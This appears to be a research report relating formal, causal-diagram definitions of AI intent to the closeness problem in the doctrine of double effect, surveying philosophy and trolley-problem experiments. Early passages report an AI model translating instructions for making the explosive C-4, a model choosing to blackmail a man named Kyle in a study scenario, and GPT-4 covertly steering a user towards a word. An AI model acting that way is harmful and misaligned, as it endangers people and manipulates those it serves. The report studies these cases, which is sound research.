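- *The ambulance.* A user thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised aspirin unless he was allergic. The researchers took this as evidence that it had intended him to seek medical help.
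- *The "banana" game.* Instructed to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 answered a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana but continued when he mentioned an apple. In another version, the instructions said that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey". GPT-4 first steered him towards "monkey" and moved on once he had said it.
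- *The translation.* GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused.

In the translation case, the behavioural definition, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, because it acted differently when the user was guaranteed to know how. Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the added sentence named it, just as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Teaching the user to make C-4 would then be unintentional. Or GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the added sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, in which case teaching the user may have been intentional. GPT-4's two replies fit both readings, so choosing between them requires a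 model of its beliefs, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

The ambulance case has a related weakness. The added sentence implies that someone has called for help, that help will arrive, and that trained people will soon take over. A modeller could give each of these its own variable, and GPT-4's change of advice doesn't show which one mattered. Telling an assistant that "this user already trusts you" would raise the same problem, because the sentence could fix reliance, lasting trust or both. The GPT-4 examples are also individual conversations chosen to illustrate a method, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would behave this way.

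The later paper *Thought Branches* (2025) studied a scenario in which a model could use evidence of an affair to blackmail a man called Kyle. The researchers inserted sentences into the model's written reasoning and measured the change in how often it chose blackmail. Sentences obtained by resampling the model's own reasoning had larger and more consistent effects than sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models. So if a handwritten sentence leaves behaviour unchanged, the outcome it describes may still affect the model's choice.

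### Can behaviour reveal which variables an agent uses?

Ward and colleagues support their use of behaviour with a theorem from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). Under this theorem, if an agent chooses well across a large enough range of changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct a causal model of that environment from the agent's choices. Richens and Everitt present this as a reply to the concern that definitions of intent and incentives are impractical because they require causal models that are hard to learn.

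To see how the reconstruction works, suppose an adviser tells people whether to carry an umbrella and gets a utility of 1 if the advice matches the weather. We want to know how probable it thinks rain is. We tell it that a machine will keep the sky dry with probability q, and that otherwise the weather will take its course. At q = 0 it recommends an umbrella, and as we raise q, it switches to advising against one at q = 0.375. It must consider rain and dry weather equally likely at that point, so (1 − 0.375) × p = 0.5, and its probability of rain without the machine is p = 0.8. The proof repeats this step along the causes of utility and recovers the arrows as well as the probabilities, except in finely tuned cases. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and the errors shrink as the agent gets closer to optimal utility.

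We had to know what to ask about before we questioned the machine, and rain was already a variable because the machine acts on it. In their worked proof, Richens and Everitt assume that the observer knows the set of chance variables and the utility function. They also note that changing the set of variables is not naturally an intervention. The theorem therefore shows how to recover the relations among variables that the observer supplies, but not how to discover the agent's own list of variables.

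*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, a commentary on the theorem, makes this point with an example about health. An observer could question the same person or language model about sodium intake, blood pressure and arterial stiffness, or about dietary habits, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy. Either list would yield a causal model of the agent's implied beliefs. The commentary argues that neither should count as the agent's "world model", because a model inside the agent would have its own categories whatever the observer asked.

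The theorem also assumes that the decision affects no variable that affects utility, which excludes every case where trust could be a means. Richens and Everitt expected that others could relax this assumption, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version for agents whose actions change their environment. Their algorithm learns from an agent's optimal policies under interventions, so it still needs variables to intervene on. The original theorem recovers only the causes of utility. When the assistant's utility depends on task success alone, lasting trust isn't one of those causes, so the assistant's choices could not show whether or how it represents lasting trust.

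### Recent tests on language models

Researchers have since tested language models for goals more systematically than in the GPT-4 conversations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) asked a language-model agent to reach a goal square in a grid world, varying the size of the grid and the number of obstacles. The agent coped well with changes that left the difficulty the same and with tasks that required intermediate goals, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. Consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability instead of the absence of a goal, so the paper combines behavioural tests with probes of the model's internal representations. In a grid world, the experimenters define the goal, the obstacles and the distractions themselves, so they don't face the choice between reliance and lasting trust.

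*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that one can fill in an assistant's goals by imagining how a person would approach the same task. The researchers let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals in a learning task from cognitive science. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either exploited a single solution or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved similarly. The researchers caution that the result has yet to be confirmed in applied settings.

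Asking the model directly has its own problem, because experimenters can manipulate its answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), experimenters put an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When the experimenters added the matching concept to its internal activity earlier in the conversation, it claimed to have meant the word. The concept had to be present before the word appeared, so the model's answer seems to draw on its earlier internal state and not only on the text. But the model was still claiming to have meant a word that the experimenters had inserted. The experiment also concerns the choice of a word, which is much simpler than an effect on a user over several weeks.

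## What is the closeness problem in the doctrine of double effect?

According to the *doctrine of double effect*, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Thomas Aquinas usually gets the credit for the idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. He held that a man may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends to save his own life and not to kill, and uses no more violence than he needs. The doctrine therefore depends on how narrowly people may describe their own intentions, which moral philosophers have argued about for decades.

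Joseph Mangan gave a standard modern formulation in 1949. A person may perform an action that he foresees will have a good effect and a bad one if it meets four conditions:

1. The action itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. He intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. He has a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

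Traditional Catholic writers treat the ban on intending an innocent person's death as absolute. Others hold only that a harm needs a stronger justification when someone causes it as a means.

The usual illustration compares two pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber (some writers call him strategic) destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the raid will also kill civilians nearby. Even if both raids kill the same number of people with the same certainty, the doctrine condemns the first and may permit the second.

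The doctrine of double effect does not excuse every harm that someone merely foresees. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compares merchants who sell cooking oil they know is poisonous with gravediggers who give away the same oil to get orders for graves. Only the gravediggers aim at anyone's death, but she counts both groups as murderers because earning a living does not justify what either group does.

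### Telling the two bombers apart

Both bombers expect civilians to die, but neither wants those deaths for their own sake. To find the difference between them, Bennett asks in *Morality and Consequences* (1981) whether each bomber would still have flown if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on which of his other beliefs change as well.

- If nothing else changes, the terror bomber still believes that his raid will lower morale, and the tactical bomber still believes that his will destroy the factory. Both fly.
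- If each man revises everything that he would infer from the absence of deaths, the terror bomber concludes that morale will hold. The tactical bomber concludes that the factory will survive too, because bombs that destroyed it would have killed the people around it. Both stay at home.
- If each man revises only his beliefs about what the deaths would have led to, the terror bomber stays at home and the tactical bomber flies, since the factory's destruction is not an effect of the deaths.

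On the third reading, one of the two men intends civilian deaths and the other does not. Bennett accepts this distinction but cannot see why it should matter morally. It has often seemed to matter because an agent who needs a death will pursue it. In Foot's example, the driver of a runaway tram steers towards one man to avoid five, and if that man finds a foothold and survives, the driver does not get out and kill him. A judge who has an innocent man executed to pacify a mob must try again if the hanging fails. But Foot and Bennett both point out that this contrast depends on uncertainty about the outcome, and the doctrine is supposed to hold even when the deaths are certain.

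The closeness problem begins when we try to decide which harms an agent intends. Being sure that it is worse to intend a harm than to foresee it doesn't tell us which harms those are.

### Blown to pieces, or only seeming dead

Foot describes cave explorers who let a fat man lead them out of a cave. He gets stuck in the mouth, trapping the others behind him as floodwater rises. They have a stick of dynamite. In one version of the story he would drown with them, and in another he would survive. Suppose they blow him up and then argue that his death was only a foreseen consequence: "We didn't want to kill him … only to blow him into small pieces."

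Foot called this ridiculous and thought supporters of the doctrine would reject it, but added that they would have considerable difficulty explaining where to draw the line. She was answering the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who had made a similar point about craniotomy, an operation in which a surgeon crushes a child's skull during labour to save the mother. The surgeon needs a smaller skull, and the child's death does nothing to help the mother. Foot replied that even if the crushing and the death are two events, they are "much too close" for the doctrine to treat the death as a side effect. She then asked what the criterion of closeness was, and left the question open.

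Bennett's terror bomber is the other standard example of the problem. As *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) summarises the case, the bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. Her plan would have worked just as well if they then miraculously came back to life, so she could claim to intend only their apparent deaths.

Bennett's test now gives the wrong result. The potholers would light the fuse even if they believed that the man would somehow survive in pieces, because the exit would still be clear. The terror bomber would fly even if she believed that her victims would only lie still for a year or two. When an agent describes her plan this finely, it no longer includes the deaths, and the terror bomber's intentions look as innocent as the tactical bomber's. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes the general worry that what looks like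 a bad effect the agent directly intends may, on closer examination, be a neutral effect closely connected to a bad one she foresees. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) presents the doctrine as the intended basis for humanitarian law's distinction between terror bombing and strategic bombing, a distinction that such a "sophisticated" terror bomber would threaten.

### A short answer, and why it falls short

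The obvious reply to the terror bomber is that she makes the civilians seem dead by killing them. William FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, argues that she has mistaken an earlier step in her plan for a side effect. She has no bombs that merely knock people out and can't work miracles, so she drops lethal bombs because killing people is an effective way to make them look dead. She would be just as happy if a miracle made them look dead without killing them, but this shows only that their deaths are not her ultimate end.

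*Plans and their Accomplishment* gives the same answer but concedes that it won't deal with more sophisticated cases. The terror bomber can instead claim that her means was to strike the civilians hard enough to leave them looking dead, and that their deaths were a side effect of the blow. The answer also doesn't apply to the potholers, because they don't blow the man up by killing him.

If we say that the terror bomber kills people as a means of making them seem dead, the doctrine may also condemn killing in self-defense, the kind of case that Aquinas introduced it to justify. Some theorists hold that a person who uses lethal force against an attacker may intend only to incapacitate him, so that his death is a side effect. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) finds this plausible, and warns that anyone who says that the bomber kills as a means may also have to say that the defender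 kills as a means of incapacitating the attacker.

### Accepting narrow intentions

One response is to accept the potholers' description of what they intend. Intentions are states of mind, and a person can have one thing in mind without another even when the two are identical. Simon Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, quotes an example from Alison Hills, in which a bomber intends to destroy a ball-bearing factory but doesn't intend to destroy the largest factory in the city, although they are the same building. If a person can intend one without the other even when they are identical, it is hard to see why someone who intends one thing must also intend another that is merely close to it.

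This strict view matches how intention works in ordinary explanation, but the doctrine then forbids very little. Foot objected that Hart's reading would make nonsense of the doctrine "from the beginning". Someone who accepts narrow intentions can answer that other principles condemn the potholers. Foot came to prefer a distinction between negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, and positive duties to help them. The judge would injure one man in order to help others, which is generally wrong. The tram driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can. If the fat man would otherwise survive, the potholers are in the same position as the judge.

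That deals with the cave case but doesn't distinguish the two bombers, because both injure civilians. FitzPatrick takes this as a reason to think that the distinction between intending and foreseeing explains a difference that the distinction between doing and allowing can't.

Another defence of narrow intentions is that they can still include grave injury. Being blown to pieces is a grave injury, whatever happens afterwards. If the doctrine forbids intending grave injury as well as death, then the potholers and the surgeon have already admitted to intending something it forbids. The defence works less well against the terror bomber, who can say that she intended no harm as such and only needed people to appear dead. The potholers could similarly say that they only needed the man to take up less room.

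Lawrence Masek (2010) tried to show that the strict view yields the traditional verdicts. On his account, an agent intends an effect if it is her end, or if she believes it is part of the causal sequence that will bring about her end. Suppose a bystander pushes a large man off a bridge so that his body stops a runaway trolley before it hits five people. Masek holds that the harm to the man is part of the causal sequence that saves the five, so the bystander intends it. If the bystander instead diverts the trolley onto a side track where it kills one man, that death is not part of the sequence that saves the five.

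But it was disputed from the start whether the injury is part of the causal sequence or only accompanies it. A critic can say that the man's weight stops the trolley and his injuries contribute nothing. Simon Fitzpatrick observes that Masek leaves the notion of a causal chain rather vague. The notion may also include too much. Suppose a side track loops back towards the five, and a heavy object on it will slow the train, but a man is standing in front of the object. The train kills him before it reaches the object. On Fitzpatrick's reading of Masek's account, the man's death is part of the sequence and so intended, even though the rescue would have gone the same way without him.

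### What makes a harm too close?

Other defenders of the doctrine keep Foot's suggestion and look for the missing criterion. FitzPatrick reviews several candidates that fail.

Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that a single act can have many descriptions. The surgeon's crushing of the skull *is* her killing of the child, since she does nothing further to kill it. But being the same act is not enough to make the killing intended. Turning the trolley *is* also killing the man on the side track, so by that criterion everyone who turns it would intend his death.

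Logical entailment is too narrow a test of closeness, because it is logically possible for a child to survive with a crushed skull. Causal inevitability is too broad. If every certain effect counted as intended, a tactical bomber who was sure that civilians would die would be no different from a terror bomber. Hart also suggested that a harm might be too close if acts of that kind invariably bring it about, but the philosopher Warren Quinn gave counterexamples. FitzPatrick thinks the proposal is misguided anyway, because closeness depends on how the means and the harm are related in the individual case, not on how often acts of that type do harm.

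FitzPatrick's own criterion concerns states of affairs instead of acts. An intended means is too close to a harm when it *constitutes* the harm and does not merely cause it. In the cave case, the dynamite causes the man to be in pieces, and in the circumstances, his being in pieces constitutes his being killed. In the trolley case, the trolley's change of direction is a separate state of affairs from the killing of the man on the side track, which happens later and further down the line. FitzPatrick compares the cave case to shooting at a target, since nobody can aim at a spot on the target without aiming at the target.

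The same reasoning answers the terror bomber's revised claim. If she knows how her bombs work, she cannot intend people to be struck by an ordinary lethal bomb so as to look dead without also intending them to be killed, because the two are too closely related. If she or the surgeon regrets the deaths and would avoid them if there were another way, then the deaths are not ends, but they may still be means.

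FitzPatrick restricts the criterion to natural relations because of cases like the following. A university rule makes any student with an F ineligible for financial aid, and a teacher who knows and dislikes the rule gives an F to a student who has earned it. Having the F constitutes being ineligible, but it seems wrong to insist that she intended to take away his funding. FitzPatrick considers accepting that she did, but prefers to say that other people made the rule, so she can dissociate herself from it. The surgeon cannot attribute the connection between an intact skull and survival to anyone else.

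### Where constitution gives out

The criterion works best when the means and the death happen to the same body at the same moment. FitzPatrick tests it on cases where they happen at different times or to different things. A woman cuts an attacker on Monday to distract him while she escapes, and foresees that he will die of the wound on Tuesday. The cut and the death are distinct events, so she can intend the cut without intending the death. In another case, a surgeon removes a pregnant woman's cancerous uterus, and the fetus dies almost at once. The two events are close in time, but one happens to the uterus and the other to the fetus, and FitzPatrick again finds that the first causes the second rather than constituting it.

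Many cases fall between a man who dies as he explodes and a man who dies a day after being cut, and in some of them nobody can say whether the death is a separate event from the injury. A critic will say that the obscurity of "too close" has only moved into the notion of an event. FitzPatrick accepts that there are grey areas but denies that they matter much, just as dusk doesn't stop anyone from telling day from night. He offers no necessary and sufficient conditions for constitution and doubts that anyone could give them without false precision.

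This is a fair reply to the complaint about vagueness, but it is less satisfying when the verdict on a clear case seems to depend on how one describes it. FitzPatrick discusses a pilot who obliterates an area to kill one militant, knowing that civilians are there too. He argues that destroying the area constitutes destroying whoever is in it, as erasing a computer file constitutes erasing its text, so the pilot can't call the civilian deaths a side effect. Yet the civilians' presence is as incidental to the pilot as the fetus's presence is to the surgeon who removes the uterus, and in both cases the victim is inside the thing on which the agent acts. If the area includes its occupants, it is unclear why the uterus does not include the fetus, and if the fetus is a separate object, perhaps the civilians are too. FitzPatrick could answer that the explosion itself tears the civilians apart, while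 removing the uterus only starts a short sequence that ends in death. That difference is real, but it makes the verdict depend on how the victims die, not on the relation between a container and its contents.

FitzPatrick does not regard the pilot who destroys the area as equivalent to a terror bomber. He thinks it is typically worse to seek civilians out, as the terror bomber does, than to act in spite of them, as the pilot does. So even on his account, what an agent intends doesn't capture everything that seemed to separate the original pair.

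### Involvement instead of harm

Quinn proposed in 1989 to replace the question of whether the agent intends the harm with a distinction between *direct* and *indirect* agency. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves her purpose, and that involvement contributes to their harm. In indirect agency, either she intends no such involvement or the involvement she intends does not contribute to their harm.

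Even if the terror bomber claims she intended the civilians only to appear dead, she still meant to involve them in an explosion for her own purposes, and the explosion killed them. The potholers likewise meant to involve the fat man in a blast. Someone who diverts the trolley, by contrast, has no use for the man on the side track and would do the same if the track were empty. Quinn's underlying objection is to treating people "as if they were then and there for [one's] purposes". Under his principle, direct agency can be justified, but it needs a larger benefit than indirect agency that does the same harm.

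Bennett later offered two counterexamples, and FitzPatrick shows that neither works. In one, doctors isolate infectious patients until protective masks arrive, knowing that the masks will come too late to save the patients. The doctors intend the isolation, but the disease kills the patients. In the other, a man swims out through a storm with a rescue line for a sinking ship and expects to drown. This isn't a case of Quinn's direct agency, which requires a violation of the victim's rights, because the swimmer volunteered.

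Fischer and his co-authors give a more damaging case. Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library but would feel awkward with Sam sitting there, so he gets Sam to leave with a made-up story about music at a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing on the road and foresees that one of them will kill Sam, and one does. This is direct agency, because Jack deliberately involved Sam in something that served Jack's purpose, and Sam died as a result. But Sam's death was of no use to Jack, so the structure of his motives resembles that of the tactical bomber's.

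One could defend Quinn by requiring the harm to come from precisely the aspect of the involvement that served the agent. Sam's absence from the library served Jack, but the drive killed Sam, so Jack's agency becomes indirect. The same requirement, however, makes the terror bomber's agency indirect, although hers was the case that led Quinn to revise the doctrine. Her purpose is served by the civilians' seeming dead, which she could in principle have achieved with special effects, while the harm comes from their actually dying. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn still needs to specify how close the useful aspect must be to the harm. This objection is stronger than those based on intuitions about particular cases, because it shows that the closeness problem remains even when the doctrine asks whether the agent intends the victims' involvement rather than their harm.

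Fischer and his co-authors also attack Quinn's moral claim that direct agency is harder to justify than indirect agency. Suppose a bomb is in a box next to some valuable books. In one version, we send Mary, who doesn't know about the bomb, to carry the box away, and it kills her. In another, we carry the box to the far table where Mary is working, and run. Sending her is direct agency, because her carrying the box saves the books. Leaving the bomb beside her is indirect, because her presence doesn't help us. Fischer and his co-authors think the two acts are equally hard to justify. A defender of Quinn might still insist that using Mary as an unwitting porter adds to the wrong, and I doubt the example alone would change his mind.

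The bombing examples are harder for Quinn to handle. In a case he attributes to David Lewis, enemy leaders watching from a distance lose heart when they see bombs explode over a city, an instant before the blast reaches the people below. The bomber's plan doesn't require affecting those people physically. Quinn answers that she still intends to explode bombs in their vicinity, and so involves them. Fischer and his co-authors then change the case so that the leaders lose heart because of an optical illusion during the plane's final approach, after which the bombs will drop automatically. Quinn would have to call this indirect agency unless an illusion about people counts as involving them, but the killing seems no easier to justify than in Lewis's case.

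FitzPatrick gives a variant in which a bomber plans to destroy an evacuated city so that the enemy government, which doesn't know it is empty, will believe the inhabitants are dead. At the last minute he learns that they have returned, and he bombs the city anyway. Because he was ready to bomb it empty, their presence serves no purpose of his, so Quinn can't group the raid with terror bombing. FitzPatrick can, because he holds that destroying a city constitutes destroying the people in it.

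Under Quinn's principle, the woman who cuts her attacker also gets no credit for not intending his death. She intends to involve him in something that she knows will kill him, so any justification has to come from elsewhere, such as his having forfeited his right not to be attacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the proposal makes more acts suspect. If permissible acts such as lethal self-defence are among them, the doctrine no longer explains why they are permissible.

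### A problem with two sides

Attempts to fix the doctrine tend to define intention either too narrowly or too broadly. If intention is defined narrowly, it is hard to see why a surgeon who performs a craniotomy, or any other operation that kills a fetus to save the mother, intends the death when a surgeon who removes a cancerous uterus does not. If it is defined broadly, it is hard to see why both surgeons don't intend the death. The encyclopedia cites philosophers who have raised each objection and adds that no clear resolution has emerged. It refers readers to a 2015 survey of the proposals, *So Close, Yet So Far* by Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, which argues that the solutions "fall short".

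Joshua Stuchlik replied to Nelkin and Rickless in 2017 and returned to the problem in a book on double effect. In *The Closeness Problem*, Stuchlik (2021) sets out to answer the objection. As he states it, intentions are so fine-grained that an agent hardly ever needs to intend harm. The doctrine would therefore miss many objectionable acts unless its defenders added a criterion for when a harm is too close to what the agent intends, and such a criterion is extremely difficult to specify. The claim that the agent need not intend harm is weaker where her plan already includes a grave injury, as in the cave, than where it includes only an appearance or an explosion in the sky.

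Lee (2025), in *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, observes that philosophers have stated the objection in different ways and paid too little attention to the differences. An answer to one version may therefore not answer another, just as the short answer to the terror bomber case did not resolve the potholers case. Lee argues that the strongest version may be a dilemma that combines two existing formulations, and that this dilemma remains unsolved.

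### Which version fits people's judgements?

Psychologists have asked whether ordinary people apply something like the doctrine without knowing it. In many studies, across ages and cultures, most people say a bystander may divert a trolley from five people towards one, but may not push a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The difference shrinks but usually persists when the bystander drops the man by pressing a button instead of pushing him.

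Simon Fitzpatrick points out that this pattern supports the doctrine only on some accounts of intention. If people thought of intentions as narrowly as the potholers do, they would regard the large man's injuries as a side effect and should permit pushing him. He works out what FitzPatrick's, Masek's and Quinn's accounts would predict if people applied them unconsciously, and compares the predictions with published experiments.

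Waldmann and Dieterich (2007) asked participants whether someone should divert a trolley from a bus carrying ten people towards a bus carrying two. In one version the side track was separate, and in the other it looped back, so the trolley would have hit the ten if the bus carrying two had not stopped it. Participants generally approved of diverting the trolley in both versions, with no significant difference between them. An empty bus would presumably have stopped the trolley equally well, so the two passengers were not necessary to the plan and Quinn's account permits the diversion. On the other two accounts, the loop should have made the diversion worse.

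When John Mikhail presented participants with the case of the man standing in front of a heavy object, most judged it permissible to divert the train. Waldmann and Wiegmann (2010) described a train carrying one passenger towards five workers. Controllers could send another train into it, and the collision would throw the passenger against the brake lever, killing him and saving the five. Participants gave this action high ratings, although the plan could not work without the passenger.

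| Case | FitzPatrick's account | Masek's account | Quinn's account | Participants' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus with two people stops the trolley | Harm intended | Harm intended | Indirect agency | Generally approved |
| Man in front of a heavy object | Side effect | Harm intended | Indirect agency | Most judged it permissible |
| Passenger thrown against the brake | Harm intended | Harm intended | Direct agency | High ratings |

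Simon Fitzpatrick concludes that Quinn's version fits the data best of the three, though the brake case is a difficulty for all of them. Joshua Greene reported another such difficulty. A strong majority of his participants approved of sending a second trolley into a man beside an alarm, so that the collision would set off the alarm and cut the power to the trolley threatening five others.

The results on looping tracks conflict. Mikhail found that people were less willing to divert the train when the man's own body would slow it than when he merely stood in front of an object that would. Hauser and colleagues (2007) found something similar, but Greene and colleagues (2009) found no significant difference. Greene's group attributed the earlier result to wording that called the man a "heavy object" in only one scenario. Liao and colleagues (2012) told participants explicitly that the trolley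 would kill the five if it didn't hit the man. Participants still tended to permit the diversion, more so if they had just read the ordinary side-track case. This counts against Quinn's version of the doctrine, under which the diversion should be impermissible.

Waldmann and his colleagues offer a rival explanation without the concept of intention, in which people attend to whatever the agent acts on. If he redirects a trolley, they think about the people it was going to hit, and if he pushes a man, they think about the man. This *intervention myopia* explains why people approve of turning the trolley onto a looping track, but not Mikhail's finding that their judgments depend on what the man's body does. Simon Fitzpatrick thinks the evidence does not clearly favor either this hypothesis or Quinn's version. The experiments also asked different questions. Waldmann's group asked whether the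 agent *should* act, while Mikhail asked whether it was permissible, and one can think an act permissible without thinking that anyone should do it.

Another reason for caution about verdicts on intention is Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. The encyclopedia illustrates the effect with a man who diverts a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. Anyone who says that this man intends the workman's death, but that a bystander who moves the switch in the same way to save five people does not, has let moral judgement settle the question of intention. Simon Fitzpatrick replies that judgements about intention may still influence moral judgements, and that what people say about intention may come from a different process than the one behind their moral verdicts. But if the effect occurs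 in the cave case, we may be certain that the potholers must have intended the man's death partly because we are certain that they should not have killed him.

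## Is choosing variables the same problem as closeness?

The potholers say they wanted the fat man in pieces without wanting him dead. Similarly, a developer might say the assistant wanted the user's reliance without wanting her lasting trust. Both separate what the agent needs from something that comes with it. To see how similar the two problems are, we can put the terror bomber into a causal influence diagram and test her as we tested the assistant.

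A short search found no author who has drawn this comparison, so the argument below is this report's own. In related work, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accepted that their verdict on the looping trolley changes when the hit and the death share a variable. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) describes two earlier efforts to write the doctrine as a logic program, only one of which uses counterfactuals.

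*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) presents a formal model that starts from a list of consequences, a set of causal mechanisms, and a relation that records which consequences each action aims at. The model rules out an action if a negative consequence is the causal means to a positive one, or if the balance of consequences is not positive. Whoever writes the list must first decide whether "dead" and "seem dead" are one consequence or two.

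### The terror bomber in one variable and in two

Suppose a raid strikes the civilians with probability 0.9, and everyone it strikes dies and seems dead. If the civilians seem dead, the enemy surrenders with probability 0.8. If they don't, it fights on. The bomber's utility is 1 if the enemy surrenders and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for flying and 0 for staying at home. These numbers are invented, and are the same as those used for the assistant's explained answer.

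If a modeller uses one variable for both being dead and seeming dead, there is a single path from the raid to surrender. With two variables, the modeller has to decide how to connect them. In a *chain*, the civilians seem dead because they are dead. In a *fork*, the blast causes both, and neither causes the other. The table shows what happens to expected utility if the bomber still flies but the civilians live or die as they would have without the raid.

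| Drawing | Arrows | Expected utility | Verdict on the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | Raid → struck → dead → surrender | 0 | Sought |
| Fork | Raid → struck → seem dead → surrender, with a side arrow from struck to dead | 0.72 | Incidental |
| Chain | Raid → struck → dead → seem dead → surrender | 0 | Sought |

The merged drawing differs from the fork in the same way that drawing 2 of the assistant differs from drawing 1. In the fork, no arrow leads from death towards surrender, just as in drawing 1 no arrow leads from lasting trust towards task success. Merging death with the appearance of death makes the verdict positive, because the bomber needs the appearance and the merged node includes it.

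The chain has no counterpart among the drawings of the assistant, because lasting trust forms only after the user has acted on the answer. The chain corresponds to FitzPatrick's first reply to the bomber, that she makes people seem dead by killing them. The fork corresponds to the bomber's more careful claim that the impact is her means and death is its side effect. So the bomber's two variables leave open whether the deaths cause the appearance of death or the impact causes both, and the verdict depends on which is true.

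For ordinary bombs, the chain seems the better diagram if the civilians have to go on appearing dead. Anyone the blast had only stunned would get up, go to hospital or write to their family, and the enemy would find out they were alive. The fork suits a plan that needs only an aerial photograph taken minutes after the raid. Bennett's bomber needs the civilians to seem dead until the war ends, so splitting the variable does not help her.

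The incentive test changes only the deaths and lets the appearance follow from them, so in the chain it shows that she needed the deaths. She might object that a miracle could have kept the civilians alive and still made them look dead, but that miracle changes two variables at once.

The bomber can still say that she needs bodies that lie still for months, and that their being dead is a further fact. The question then becomes whether "still for months" and "dead" are two variables at all, rather than which way an arrow runs. This is the same closeness problem as in the potholer case.

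### Philosophical answers as rules for variables

Each main answer to the closeness problem suggests a rule a modeller could follow. The table applies these rules to the original assistant, whose utility depends only on task success.

| Answer | Rule for the modeller | Reliance | Lasting trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict view | Split wherever the agent could want one thing without the other | Sought | Incidental |
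| Closeness | Merge whatever is near enough | Sought | Sought, if near enough to reliance |
| Constitution | Merge only what nobody could set separately | Sought | Incidental |
| Direct agency | Look for any state of the user that is useful to the agent and leads to harm | Useful | Counts against the assistant if it is harmful |

#### Splitting as finely as possible

The strict view accepts the agent's narrowest description of her means. In a case of lethal self-defence like those in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, a modeller who follows this view gives "incapacitated" and "killed" separate nodes.

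For the assistant, the rule gives drawing 1, in which reliance is sought and lasting trust is incidental. Splitting the variables further would not also clear the assistant of seeking reliance, because splitting can separate a side effect from a node but can't remove a cause from a path. Suppose the task requires the user to enter a formula in a spreadsheet, and the developer says the assistant needed only her keystrokes, not her confidence in the answer. If she enters the formula because the explanation convinced her, her conviction is still on the path to success, and the assistant has an incentive to influence it.

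The strict rule therefore permits less in a diagram than it seems to in the philosophical debate. Stuchlik defends a related position in *Intention and Wrongdoing* (2021), arguing that philosophers have exaggerated the closeness problem and that double effect needs no criterion of closeness. The strict rule still misses some means, such as the reasoning and the cited source in an answer where either alone is enough.

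Intentions can also be more fine-grained than any diagram. Someone can intend to destroy the ball-bearing factory without intending to destroy the largest factory in the city, even if they are the same building. A modeller cannot give that building two nodes, because nobody could destroy one and spare the other. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* warns of a related difficulty in logic, which is that systems that ignore how an agent thinks of a thing can quickly produce inconsistencies when they deal with belief and intention.

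#### Merging what is near

Closeness accounts need a measure of nearness, and one candidate is how often two variables agree. In the bomber's example, being dead and seeming dead agree in every case, so any threshold would merge them.

It is harder to decide whether to merge reliance and lasting trust, because how often they agree depends on how the assistant answers. After an explained answer, 63 of every 100 users have both and nine have neither, so the two variables agree for 72 users. After a bare answer, 28 have both and 54 have neither, so they agree for 82. A modeller who merged variables that agree at least 80 per cent of the time would therefore merge these two if he watched the assistant give bare answers, but not if he watched it give explanations.

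A threshold also gives the wrong result when a side effect becomes reliable. Suppose nearly everyone who acted on an answer came away with lasting trust, and nobody else did. The rule would merge acting on the answer with lasting trust and count both as sought, although the assistant would still gain nothing from the trust. FitzPatrick's objection to treating every inevitable harm as intended applies here too.

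#### Merging only what nobody could set separately

FitzPatrick counts a harm as too close to the intended means when the means constitutes it. The nearest equivalent for a diagram is to merge two variables only if they cannot be set separately. Reliance and lasting trust can be set separately, since a favourable review after the task can change lasting trust alone. They therefore remain two variables, and the verdict is the same as in drawing 1.

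FitzPatrick discusses an example from Bennett with almost the same structure. A politician destabilises a trade union in December to prevent a strike at Christmas. He foresees that this will eventually destroy the union, but he needs only the disruption in December. FitzPatrick holds that the politician does not intend the union's destruction, which is a distinct and later event. Likewise, the assistant needs the user to act on today's answer, but it does not need her to be disposed to do anything next month. FitzPatrick adds that one may still condemn the politician, because he should not have done something that would foreseeably destroy the union.

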